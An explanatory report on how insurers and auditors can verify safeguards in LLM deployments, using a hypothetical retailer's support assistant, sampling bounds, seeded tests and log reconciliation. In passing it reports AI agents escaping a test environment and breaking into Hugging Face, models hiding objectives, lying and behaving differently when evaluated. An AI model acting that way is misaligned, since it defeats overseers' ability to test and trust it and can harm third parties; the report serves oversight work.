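# Which LLM deployment safeguards an outsider can verify

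## What underwriters and auditors are asked to confirm

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes responses to written requests. Shops, banks, hospitals and law firms now use LLMs with customers and staff. These organisations, called deployers, usually rent the model from the developer that trained it. LLMs fail in ways that older software rarely does. They can produce false statements in confident prose, disclose private information, or follow a user's instructions against the deployer's wishes. Deployers therefore add safeguards, which are measures to prevent, catch or limit harm, and describe them to customers, regulators and insurers.

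Five safeguards are common in these descriptions: logging, output filters, retrieval grounding, human escalation and red-teaming. Insurance underwriters and external auditors who read the descriptions are outsiders, because they don't run the system and see only what the deployer gives them access to.

### The parts of a deployment

A hypothetical retailer has a support assistant that handles 10,000 conversations a day. The assistant answers from company policy documents and can issue refunds. The model is only one part of the assistant, and the other parts are also involved when a customer writes that a kettle bought five weeks ago has stopped working.

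The retailer's software combines the customer's message with the system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the customer does not see. These might tell the model to discuss only orders and products, and never to refund more than $200 without approval. The software then searches the document store, which holds the returns policy and the warranty terms, and adds the passages that seem relevant. The model receives all this as text and writes a response. The retailer has also connected the model to tools, which are programs it can call to act outside the conversation. The response may therefore include a request to refund $35 to the customer's card. Filters check the text going into the model and the text coming out. Human staff take over some conversations. Logs record the messages, passages, refunds and filter decisions if someone has set them up to do so.

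Most of these parts can change separately. An employee can rewrite the system prompt in a minute, and a developer can update the model while the retailer's own software stays the same. A description of the assistant that was accurate in January may therefore be wrong by March.

Each safeguard applies to some of these parts. Logging records what the system received, produced and did, so that someone can reconstruct an incident later. An output filter, also called a guardrail, is software that checks the model's response and blocks or changes it before it reaches the user. Retrieval grounding means fetching documents when a question is asked and requiring the answer to rest on them. The kettle answer, for example, should come from this retailer's returns policy, not from what the model learned about returns policies in general during training. Human escalation passes a case, such as any refund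 above $200, to a person who can correct or decide it. In red-teaming, testers look for weaknesses by deliberately trying to make the system fail. This produces a report and may lead to repairs.

At this retailer's volume, a fault that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 will occur about once a day. An outsider who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have about a 1 percent chance of seeing it.

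### The underwriter's question and the auditor's

An underwriter works for an insurer and decides whether to accept a risk, at what premium and on what terms. The evidence is usually a form the applicant fills in, perhaps followed by a call with the applicant's broker. The underwriter does not need certainty about any one retailer, because the insurer spreads its errors over many policies and can charge a higher premium when in doubt. But the underwriter has to consider everything that could go wrong with the assistant that the policy covers, because the insurer would have to pay for it.

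Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, writing for the law firm Slaughter and May, report that underwriters now send questionnaires about AI, covering acceptable use policies, staff training and the protocols that keep a human involved in decisions. Most of the questions concern what a company has written down. The retailer could truthfully answer yes to all of them even if a software update had switched off the $200 limit some weeks earlier.

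Some underwriters examine an applicant's AI systems and governance before granting cover, much as a technical auditor would, according to *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025). The obstacle to these examinations is cost. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports annual premiums for standalone AI policies ranging from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand, and a premium at the low end would not pay for a day of a skilled tester's time.

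An auditor gives an opinion on a written claim, normally one made by the deployer's management. The two sides agree on what would count as meeting the claim, then the auditor gathers evidence and reports whether the claim holds. The contract usually gives the auditor access to internal documents, interviews with staff, the system's settings and samples of records from an agreed period. Sometimes it also allows the auditor to run tests. An underwriter normally gets far less access. However, the deployer generally pays for the audit and has a large say in which claim the auditor examines.

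If the retailer claims that staff approve every refund above $200, an auditor can match the refund records to approvals and give a well-founded opinion. An underwriter who received that opinion would still not know whether the assistant was granting $190 refunds to people who never bought anything.

Neither the underwriter nor the auditor can see much of the model, and often the deployer cannot either. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) that insurers can more easily cover a company that controls its own model than one that rents a model it did not build and cannot inspect. The retailer is the second kind of company. An outsider can examine its filters, documents, refund limits and staff procedures, but has to judge the model largely by its responses.

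### Presence, operation and effect

A claim of presence is a claim that a safeguard exists. If a landlord tells an insurer that a house has a smoke alarm, for example, an inspector can confirm that much by looking at the ceiling.

Operation is the claim that the alarm sounds whenever there is smoke. That requires a battery that stays charged and a sensor that nobody has painted over. Pressing the test button is useful, but it shows only that the horn works at that moment.

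The third, effect, is that the alarm reduces harm, meaning that people get out sooner or less of the house burns than without it. Inspecting a single house cannot establish this. Someone has to compare many houses and allow for the possibility that people who fit smoke alarms are also more careful about fire in other ways, such as not smoking in bed.

A safeguard that reduces harm must run at least some of the time, and a safeguard that runs must exist. But a safeguard can exist without running, like a smoke alarm with a dead battery, and it can run without reducing harm, like a working alarm in a detached garage, which may wake nobody.

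For the retailer's output filter, an invoice from the supplier or a view of the settings is evidence of presence. Operation means that the filter checked every response it should have, including those in Spanish, those sent through the mobile app, and those sent on the busiest day of the year, when some systems let text through unchecked to avoid delay. Effect means that fewer customers received harmful answers than would have without the filter. A filter can check every response it should and still fail the test of effect if it blocks harmless answers about kitchen knives and passes a false statement about a warranty.

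Deployers tend to word their statements so that they seem to claim at once that a safeguard exists, always runs, and works. For example, "We filter all outputs for safety" states that a filter exists and runs on every output, but only implies that it works. An insurer's losses depend on whether the safeguard works, while the underwriter's form mostly yields evidence that it exists.

### The spread of AI exclusions in 2026

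For most of the period in which businesses adopted LLMs, standard insurance policies did not mention AI, so they covered AI losses by default. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). This began to change in January 2026, when the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional AI exclusions for commercial general liability policies, which pay when a business injures someone, damages property, or commits certain wrongs such as defamation.

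*Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes the three forms. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI, which includes LLMs. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury. The last excludes bodily injury and property damage connected with a company's products and completed work. If the retailer's assistant wrongly told a customer that a heater was safe to use in a bathroom, and the customer was hurt, an insurer that had attached the broadest form could refuse the claim. General liability policies do not normally cover refunds paid in error, even without these exclusions.

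Some insurers wrote their own, broader exclusions. CSIS quotes one proposed by W.R. Berkley that applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's allegation alone might trigger it.

*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance, counted 4,078 state-level filing records for the exclusions by July 31, 2026, up from zero in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force. Insurers file the same form state by state, so the number of companies is much smaller. CSIS puts it at more than 60 in 2026, including some of the largest insurers. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) lists W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG as having filed by April.

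The most quoted figure is that state regulators approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage. CSIS opens with it and credits *Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb Win Approval to Drop AI Insurance Coverage*, an April 23, 2026 report in The Information, a technology news outlet. PYMNTS, summarising the same report, ties the figure to requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers to take AI damage out of general liability policies. By that account, it is the approval rate for three very large insurers rather than for the whole industry.

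*Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (2026), published by the Big "I", a US association of insurance agents, relays a broader count from Insuraviews, a firm that tracks filings. In data from January 1 to April 21, Insuraviews put the approval rate at a little over 41 percent and the rejection rate below 1 percent. The two approval rates need not conflict, because many of the filings were only weeks old and some states let an insurer use a form unless the regulator objects within a set time. In both counts, regulators seldom refused a filing.

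Insurers may also choose not to use an exclusion that regulators have approved. Big "I" describes a filed form as a tool that an underwriter may apply to some accounts and not to others, and AIG told regulators that it had no current plans to apply its exclusion. But a lawyer Jergler interviewed expects the filings to lead to adoption. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are explicitly adding AI cover to their policies, while American insurers are concentrating on exclusions.

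Insurers are retreating mostly ahead of losses that they cannot estimate, not in response to a wave of claims. In October 2026, John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, spoke of "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). The retailer cannot easily pass those losses back to the developer, either. CSIS notes that OpenAI's standard business terms cap the company's total liability at what the customer paid over the previous twelve months, except for intellectual property claims.

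### What insurers cannot see

Insurers often judge a new kind of risk against nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's international think tank, applied them to generative AI. CSIS reports in its summary that generative AI fails three criteria and strains five more, but elsewhere that it fails three and strains the other six, and it lists a different set of three failed criteria in each place. Jia and colleagues, who wrote the Geneva Association's summary, single out three criteria: the maximum possible loss, the average loss amount, and information asymmetry, which is the gap between what the applicant knows and what the insurer can find out. The Geneva Association calls the evaluation inherently subjective.

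The first two concern the size of losses. A defect in a widely used model could produce claims from thousands of policyholders at once, so the usual practice of pooling unrelated risks would not work. For the average loss, CSIS cites a range from CAD 812, the cost to Air Canada of a false answer from its chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. That range exaggerates the problem for a deployer like the retailer. The settlement did not arise from a chatbot's false answer to a customer, and another item on the list, a $25 million loss at the engineering firm Arup, came from criminals who used a faked video of its executives. Only the Air Canada case resembles a support assistant's error, and an insurer cannot base a premium on a single small case.

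CSIS writes that insurers cannot see which models their customers run, how customers govern those models, or whether the safeguards they claim are even present. *LMA survey maps underwriters' views of AI loss scenarios across key lines*, from the Lloyd's Market Association, describes a mid-2025 survey with 144 responses, nearly all from underwriters. CSIS quotes its finding that "little data on AI usage is currently collected during underwriting". Underwriters had started to ask more by late 2025, but applicants still supply the answers.

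One of two resulting problems is adverse selection, in which riskier applicants are more likely to buy cover when the insurer cannot tell them apart from safer ones. Suppose two retailers give identical answers on the form, but one has working refund limits and expects to lose $20,000 a year, while the other has no working limits and expects to lose $100,000. The insurer must charge each about $60,000, before expenses. The careful retailer may well decline. The insurer then covers only the other retailer, at a premium $40,000 below that retailer's expected losses, and has to raise the price or withdraw.

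A cheap check that distinguished the careful retailer from the other one would help. If the check cost $5,000, the careful retailer could buy cover for about $25,000, including the check, but if it cost $50,000, the retailer would pay $70,000, which is more than the average premium an insurer would charge without the check.

The evidence that adverse selection already affects AI insurance is weak. In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, firms that used generative AI heavily, or had already suffered serious incidents, showed more interest in insurance. Jia and colleagues read this as a hint of adverse selection. But heavy users could also be more interested because they have more to insure, and an insurer can ask about heavy use and charge for it.

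The other problem, moral hazard, arises after the sale, when an insured party takes less care because someone else bears the loss. The Geneva Association gives an example close to the retailer's case, in which an insured company may neglect to maintain its content filters. An outsider who confirmed in January that the filter was running would miss any later neglect, so the filter's operation needs to be checked over the whole life of the policy.

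CSIS calls information asymmetry the most fundamental of the failures and argues that fixing it would make the others easier to repair. That seems right for differences between deployers. The argument is less convincing for the largest losses, which would come from the failure of a model shared by thousands of companies. Proof that one retailer's filter works does not limit those losses, and CSIS itself proposes a federal backstop for them.

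For an ordinary deployer, though, getting cover at all may soon depend on being able to prove a safeguard. The Insuraviews presenters expect some AI exclusions to be blanket and others to restore cover for AI use that is disclosed and auditable. CSIS found no national standard that American insurers could use to judge whether a deployment like the retailer's is disclosed and auditable.

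## Choosing evidence strong enough for the claim

Auditors of company accounts have long followed detailed rules on how much evidence a claim needs. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets these rules for audits of listed companies. The rules cover financial reporting, but many of the procedures those auditors test, such as a manager's approval of large payments, resemble the retailer's safeguards.

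### Design and operating effectiveness

Under *AS 2201*, the PCAOB's standard for auditing internal controls, an auditor tests a control's design and operation separately. The design is effective if the control would prevent or catch significant errors when competent people run it as prescribed. The operation is effective if the control runs as designed and the person performing it has the authority and skill to do so.

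The retailer's rule is that a person must approve any refund above $200. This rule is poorly designed if a customer can get around it by asking for two $150 refunds on the same order, and poorly operated if no supervisor works on Sundays and the software releases the money after an hour's wait.

An auditor who tests a filter's operating effectiveness checks whether the filter operated. Despite the term, a report that it "operated effectively" does not measure how many customers it protected from harmful answers.

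The PCAOB also ranks the tests an auditor can use by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. Asking staff produces the least, followed by watching them work, then reading the records. Re-performance, in which the auditor carries out the control independently, produces the most. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control works, and that includes asking through an underwriter's form.

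It takes less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than that it is working. A single unfiltered response disproves "We filter all outputs for safety". But a control can lapse occasionally and still count as effective under the standard. Almost any large system would fail if the claim were tested literally, and the insurer would learn little from the result. An outsider should therefore agree on a figure with the deployer before testing, for example that the filter checks at least 99 of every 100 responses.

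### Six kinds of evidence

The weakest evidence about an LLM deployment is a statement on a form. At most, it supports the claim that a safeguard is present, and someone can fake it by ticking a box. A false statement may also be an honest mistake. The retailer's risk manager, for instance, may be repeating what a supplier's salesperson said about the filter.

A written policy is slightly better, because an auditor can judge from it whether the safeguard's design makes sense. But it doesn't prove that the safeguard exists, since a deployer can write a policy the night before the audit or buy a template. An auditor can often detect this by checking the document's edit history or talking to two of the employees who are supposed to follow the policy.

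Inspecting the live settings gives an outsider good evidence that the safeguard was present that day. The PCAOB warns in *AS 1105*, its standard on audit evidence, that observation covers only the moment it takes place and that people may behave differently when watched. A deployer could switch the filter on for the call, or show the settings of a test copy that no customer uses. The outsider can make this harder by choosing the time, asking for the history of changes to the setting, and sending a message through the public website to see whether it appears in the system on screen. A screenshot sent by email is much weaker, because evidence an auditor obtains directly is more reliable than second-hand evidence.

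Sampled operating records are the first kind of evidence that can support a claim that a safeguard operated over weeks or months. A deployer can fake them by writing them afterwards or leaving out the bad ones. Genuine records can also mislead. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), which represents US audit firms, warns that confirming a sign-off on a review "provides little or no evidence by itself" that the control works. A supervisor can sign off on 40 refunds in a minute without reviewing any of them, so the auditor needs to see what the supervisor looked at and which requests they refused. The auditor also has to check that the records are complete, for example by comparing their total with the payment processor's statement.

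A test that the outsider runs is evidence that the safeguard was operating on the tested route at the time of the test. It can also partly show the safeguard's effect. If the deployer lets the outsider send the same requests with the filter on and then off, the difference shows how many bad responses the filter catches, but not how many customers would have been harmed. The deployer can fake such a test only if it recognises the tester.

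Technical proof uses cryptography or protected hardware to show which program ran, so the outsider doesn't have to take the deployer's word for it. One building block is a cryptographic commitment, which Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe as roughly a tamper-evident digital fingerprint of a system. Technical proof is the hardest evidence to fake, but it supports only a narrow claim about a safeguard's operation, not its effect. For example, proof that version 4.1 of a filter processed a response would be valid even if that version's list of forbidden topics were empty. A deployer could also route some of its traffic around the system that produces the proofs.

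The PCAOB states as a general rule that a large amount of weak evidence does not make up for the absence of stronger evidence. The rule applies to the policies that companies prepare for auditors, because even fifty policies do not show that a filter ran on a particular day.

How much testing a safeguard needs also depends on how it is implemented. The PCAOB generally treats an automated control as less risky than one that relies on a person, provided that the company controls who can change its software. If the $200 limit is part of the retailer's payment software, the same request will produce the same result every time. Blocking one attempted refund of $201 by each route is then strong evidence that the limit works, as long as there is also evidence that nobody has changed the code since. If the limit is only a sentence in the system prompt, the model may follow it a hundred times and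 then approve a larger refund for a customer who words the request differently. The retailer's form would describe both arrangements as a refund limit, so the form alone wouldn't show which one the retailer uses.

### What a SOC 2 report covers

A deployer may answer a request for evidence with a SOC 2 report. SOC (System and Organization Controls) is a family of examinations that accountants carry out under standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). One type of SOC 2 report covers only the design of the deployer's controls, while the other also covers their operation.

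In a Type 1 report, the auditor covers management's description of its system and whether the controls are suitably designed; in a Type 2 report, the auditor also covers whether the controls operated effectively (CPA Practice Advisor, 2017). According to the *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), an appendix to a written statement on cybersecurity in health benefit plans, a Type 2 opinion applies to a whole period and comes with a description of the auditor's tests and their results. The Discourse (2026) report, on a company that hosts online forums, covers June 1, 2025 to May 31, 2026, so an underwriter who reads it in December has evidence about a year that ended six months earlier.

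A Type 2 report is good evidence that a safeguard operated if the report covers that safeguard. The opinion covers only the controls in the description, which management writes. The criteria concern security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A company could describe an output filter as one of its controls, but the underwriter can't tell from the report's title whether it did, and has to look for the filter in the auditor's list of tests. If the filter isn't there, the report is not evidence about it, even if the opinion is clean.

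A SOC 2 report may also omit parts of an LLM deployment. Accountants perform SOC 2 examinations on organisations that provide services to others, so the retailer would probably hand over its chatbot supplier's report, which would not cover the retailer's own system prompt or refund limit. The supplier's report may use the carve-out method, which leaves out of the description the controls of companies the supplier depends on, possibly including the model's developer.

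Sometimes a SOC report is itself in doubt. The AICPA says on its *System and Organization Controls* page that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor that offers SOC services. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes a May 2026 alert to the accountants who check other firms' audit work. The AICPA told them that reading one SOC 2 file is often not enough, and that they should ask whether the timeline was reasonable and whether the auditor tailored the work to the client. Underwriters are well placed to make a similar check because they see reports from many applicants and could notice identical tests at two very different companies, which would be a bad sign.

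### What auditors take on trust

Every audit leaves some things to be taken on trust, and Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Their proposal concerns frontier developers, the companies that build models no more than about a year behind the best. The cost figures are their own estimates, which they call very uncertain.

| Level | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Estimated cost |
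|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to one system and a little internal information, usually for a few weeks | Most of what the company states about itself | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the system's internals, documents and staff interviews, over months | That the areas sampled are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | About $1 million or more |
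| AAL-3, high | All models and any process or decision, over several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks, several independent teams and unannounced inspections | That nobody has a wholly new way to evade the checks or an unknown way to break well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

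An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of queries produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the audited model is the one customers use. Neither auditor could rule out fraud by a determined company.

When the paper appeared in January 2026, a few AAL-1 pilots had taken place, and Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. One obstacle is that the auditor has to be confident of having seen everything that matters, but an employee can disable a safety feature in moments or carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick. Another is that the information an auditor most needs is often what the company most needs to keep secret. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company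 prove a statement about its system without revealing anything else, could help, but they still require too much computation to be practical at scale. The auditor must also keep monitoring after the first inspection, because a small change can invalidate its conclusions almost immediately. Brundage and colleagues estimated that, with heavy investment, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year.

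The proposal by Brundage and colleagues does not cover companies that, like the retailer, only deploy systems built by others. They do remark that an audit of such a company would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model. That requirement is too strict for some claims. An auditor can confirm that payment software rejects a $201 refund without knowing anything about the model that requested it. The requirement is more reasonable for a claim that the assistant gives accurate warranty advice, because the accuracy depends on the model.

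Most deployers also can't afford these audits. Even AAL-1 would cost about as much as the largest annual premiums that PYMNTS reported for standalone AI policies. An underwriter can still adopt the practice of listing what the auditor had to assume beside each conclusion.

### How much access an auditor needs

Researchers describe access to a model as black-box, grey-box or white-box. An auditor with black-box access sends requests and reads the responses. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each word. White-box access lets the auditor examine all of the model's internal calculations.

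For a rented model, a deployer can usually offer at most black-box access. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that this is insufficient for rigorous audits, and one later experiment supports them. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) asked teams to find a hidden objective in a language model. A team with the model's training data and its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, succeeded, while a team that could only send queries failed.

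In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found that how much access, data and compute an audit needs depends on the task. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the target model the auditors could see, how many queries they had, and how large they were.

In one task, the auditor estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The models were 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort cases into two categories. Except with the smallest auditors, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The auditor can estimate this gap from the model's outputs alone.

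In another task, auditors had to detect when the developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditors by how well they separated manipulated responses from honest ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Auditors who saw only the classifier's yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.5, however many queries they made. Seeing the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, and seeing the internal layers added roughly another 0.11 in total.

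An auditor with 3,000 conversations and no access to the models' internals scored 0.90 at detecting lies told by four large language models. With access to one internal layer, it scored 0.92 from 100 conversations and 0.98 from 3,000. These auditors did much worse on kinds of lies they had not trained on. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

An insurer that wants to know how often the retailer's assistant misstates the warranty has a task like the first one. Black-box access will probably be enough if the insurer can run enough queries. It is harder to tell from the responses whether the retailer has substituted better answers for the test. The score of 0.5 does not carry over directly, since a paragraph from an LLM reveals more than a yes or no. But the insurer can hide which queries are tests, an option the experiment did not include. The retailer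 would then have to give everyone the better answers.

Deeper access may be unavailable even after a serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that in the only external investigation, three researchers from the evaluator METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. An insurer of an ordinary retailer is unlikely to get more access than this from the developer.

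### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a safeguard fails in a share *p* of cases. The chance that one randomly chosen case is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* such cases are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The outsider looks for the failure rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

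If no failures occur in *n* independent trials, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is close to 3/*n* for large samples, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Random cases, all clean | Upper bound on failure rate | Daily failures still possible in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 4.95% | 495 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 99 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

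If the true rate were above the bound, a sample this clean would occur less than 5 percent of the time. This does not mean there is a 95 percent chance that the rate is below the bound, because that chance would also depend on what the outsider had reason to believe beforehand.

The bound falls slowly as the outsider checks more cases. At five minutes a case, 59 cases take about five hours, 300 take 25 hours and 3,000 would take 250. If software can do the checking, the outsider doesn't need to sample. The PCAOB gives automation as one reason to examine every item, and a program can match a year's refunds above $200 to their approvals in seconds. Sampling is for questions that need judgement, such as whether an answer about a warranty was true.

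A failure in the sample raises the bound. One failure in 300 cases puts it at about 1.6 percent. Discarding that sample and drawing again until one has no failures would invalidate the bound, because even a poor safeguard will eventually produce such a sample.

The outsider also has to check cases to which the safeguard applies. If one conversation in 200 includes a refund request above $200, a random sample of 300 conversations will contain one or two of them on average, with a 22 percent chance of containing none. A clean result would then provide almost no evidence about approvals. The outsider should sample from the large refunds instead.

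### When the deployer picks the sample or recognises the tester

The formula depends on random selection. Suppose that the retailer made 1,000 refunds above $200 last year and that 100 of them had no approval. Fewer than one in 500 random samples of 59 refunds would contain only approved ones. But if the retailer chooses the files, it can pick all 59 from the 900 approved refunds, and an outsider applying the formula would report a failure rate below 5 percent when the true rate was 10 percent. Under the PCAOB's standard, an auditor cannot project results from specially selected items to the whole population, even when the auditor selected them.

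A deployer can also bias a random sample by supplying an incomplete list. If the list omits the 100 unapproved refunds, no sample drawn from it will include any of them. The outsider should therefore check the list against an outside record before sampling.

A similar error occurs when the tester is recognised. If the retailer's software applies a stricter filter to an account named "audit-test", 300 clean responses bound the failure rate only for that account. This might happen without any intent to deceive, for example if staff give an auditor's account the newest version of the assistant. LLMs also often detect that they are being evaluated, and may respond differently when they do.

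### Planting test cases

A seeded test is a case that the outsider plants in normal traffic, knowing what the safeguard should do with it. Shops use mystery customers in a similar way. The closest auditing procedure in the PCAOB's standard is re-performance, but in a seeded test the deployer's system does the work and the outsider checks the result.

To test whether the retailer's assistant sends every refund request above $200 to a person, the outsider first writes down what counts as a pass. For example, the request might have to reach a supervisor within ten minutes, and no money could move before approval. The outsider then writes several hundred requests that vary in product, amount, language and wording. Some should be for less than $200, because otherwise an assistant that sent every request to a supervisor would get a perfect score.

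The outsider draws requests from this pool at random and sends them at random times, including nights and the busiest days. The requests go through the website and the mobile app, from ordinary customer accounts with real orders. They should be worded like real customers' requests, so that neither the staff nor the model can easily distinguish the tests. One senior person at the retailer gives written permission and keeps a sealed list of the cases, so that the retailer can later reverse the refunds.

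If 59 planted requests all reach a supervisor, the sampling formula puts the failure rate at no more than about 5 percent for requests like those in the pool. It gives no bound for tricks the outsider did not think of. It also does not measure how often customers make such requests, which the insurer needs to know to estimate losses.

The retailer can know that tests will come during the year, as long as it does not know when or from whom. If it cannot tell tests from customers, it can pass reliably only by keeping the safeguard running, which is what the insurer wants. The PCAOB tells auditors to vary their tests from year to year for the same reason.

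The outsider keeps a separate record of every request sent and response received, then compares it with the retailer's logs. If a planted request reached a supervisor but is missing from the logs, escalation worked but logging failed.

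## Checking logs

An outsider needs logs to check most of the other safeguards, so it makes sense to check the logs first. For the customer with the broken kettle, a useful log would hold the following.

| Entry | In the kettle conversation |
|---|---|
| Time | When each message arrived and each action took place |
| Input | The customer's message and everything else the software sent to the model |
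| Model and prompt version | Which model answered, with which settings and which system prompt |
| Retrieved documents | The passages from the returns policy and warranty terms, with their dates |
| Output | The model's response, and the text the customer saw if a filter changed it |
| Tool calls | The request to refund $35 and the payment system's reply |
| Filter decisions | What each filter checked, and whether it passed or blocked the text |
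| Human actions | Who took over, approved or refused, and what they had in front of them |

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses a hypothetical bank to show why the versions matter. The bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage, and the complaint arrives months later. By then the bank may have changed the model, the prompt or the filters, so asking the chatbot the same question again could test a different system. Ojewale and colleagues would also log who approved each change and any conditions attached. They write that many organisations now have to piece this together from configuration files, release logs and emails.

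Logs can easily record too little about human actions. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls miss failures in how people delegate work to a system and oversee it. At the retailer, an entry that reads "approved" does not show whether the supervisor saw the customer's order history or only an approval button.

### Entries that nobody wrote

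An outsider can confirm in minutes that a log exists by sending a message through the website and watching the entry appear. Confirming that the log is complete is much harder, because an outsider can't tell from the log alone whether some conversations were never recorded. If the mobile app stopped sending its conversations to the log in March, the log would look the same as if customers had stopped using the app.

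Logs can omit actions even when the deployer is honest. Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, reports that Microsoft's tool for building AI agents failed to log certain administrative actions, including some that concerned the agents' own logging, from at least August 29 to September 25, 2025. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* describes a flaw in another product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, that reportedly let users read and summarise files without leaving an entry in the audit log. Microsoft reportedly fixed it in August 2025 and chose not to notify customers, who could not have discovered the gap by reading their logs.

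*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar fault in SWE-agent, a widely used harness, which is the software around a model that calls tools on its behalf and usually also writes the log. SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several in one reply, or sent a call that the harness classed as invalid, the harness rejected the reply and prompted the model again, but logged neither the reply nor the rejection. This affected 19 of 28 runs with one model, and all 19 logs looked complete.

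### The checks, in order

The easiest check is to read a sample of entries. This quickly shows whether the log has the fields in the table and whether they are consistent with each other, for example whether a logged refund has an approval beside it. But reading is a poor way to find alterations. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 logs from coding agents, taking care to make the changes hard to spot. The best of three AI models flagged 49 percent of the altered logs and 5 percent of the originals, compared with 37 percent and 10 percent for a human panel.

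Next, the outsider plants conversations and asks for their records. Before revealing which conversations were tests, the outsider should take a copy of the full log for the period or have the retailer commit to its contents. Otherwise, the retailer can write any missing entries before handing them over. The outsider can compare the customer's message and the answer with its own notes, but it can't verify the model version or the retrieved passages.

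If the outsider plants 59 conversations at random and finds all 59 in the log, then by the sampling formula, no more than about 5 percent of records are missing. This holds only if the retailer's software processed the planted conversations as ordinary traffic. If one were missing, the bound would rise to about 8 percent, but the outsider would have a specific failure to investigate.

The bound is much weaker for any one part of the traffic. If a tenth of the retailer's customers use the mobile app, about six of the 59 planted conversations will go through it. Even if the outsider finds all six in the log, it could still be missing up to 39 percent of app conversations. An outsider who suspects that app conversations are missing should plant 59 in the app.

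Reconciliation covers all the traffic by comparing the log with a count that someone else keeps. Suppose the log shows 1.2 million calls to the model in a month, and the model provider's usage report shows 1,236,000. If the retailer can prove that its staff made 30,000 of the extra calls while testing, 6,000 remain unexplained. That is about half a percent of the total, a gap that 59 plants would probably miss. The bill alone may not be enough for this comparison, because providers usually charge by the amount of text rather than the number of calls.

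The provider's count covers only what reached the provider. An outsider can't use it to detect whether a filter decision, a human approval, or a conversation that a filter stopped before it reached the model is missing from the log. For refunds, it is better to compare the log with the payment processor's statement. The outsider should match individual transaction numbers instead of totals, since one missing refund and one duplicate entry would leave the totals equal.

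Last, the outsider checks how long the retailer keeps its logs and who can delete them. Asking for a conversation from the earliest date in the retention period tests the retention claim better than reading the policy. The outsider also needs a list of the accounts that can delete entries or switch logging off, and a record of when anyone used those permissions. Some storage services offer a write-once setting that prevents even an administrator from deleting an entry before a fixed date.

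None of this requires access to the model. Planting the conversations takes less than a day, and matching two exported lists may also take less than a day for someone who can write a short program. An underwriter's main obstacle is getting permission to see the logs and the provider's report.

### How a tamper-evident log works

Many deployers can edit their own logs. A tamper-evident log uses hashes to make such edits detectable, though it doesn't prevent them. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing even one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character hash for a text of any length.

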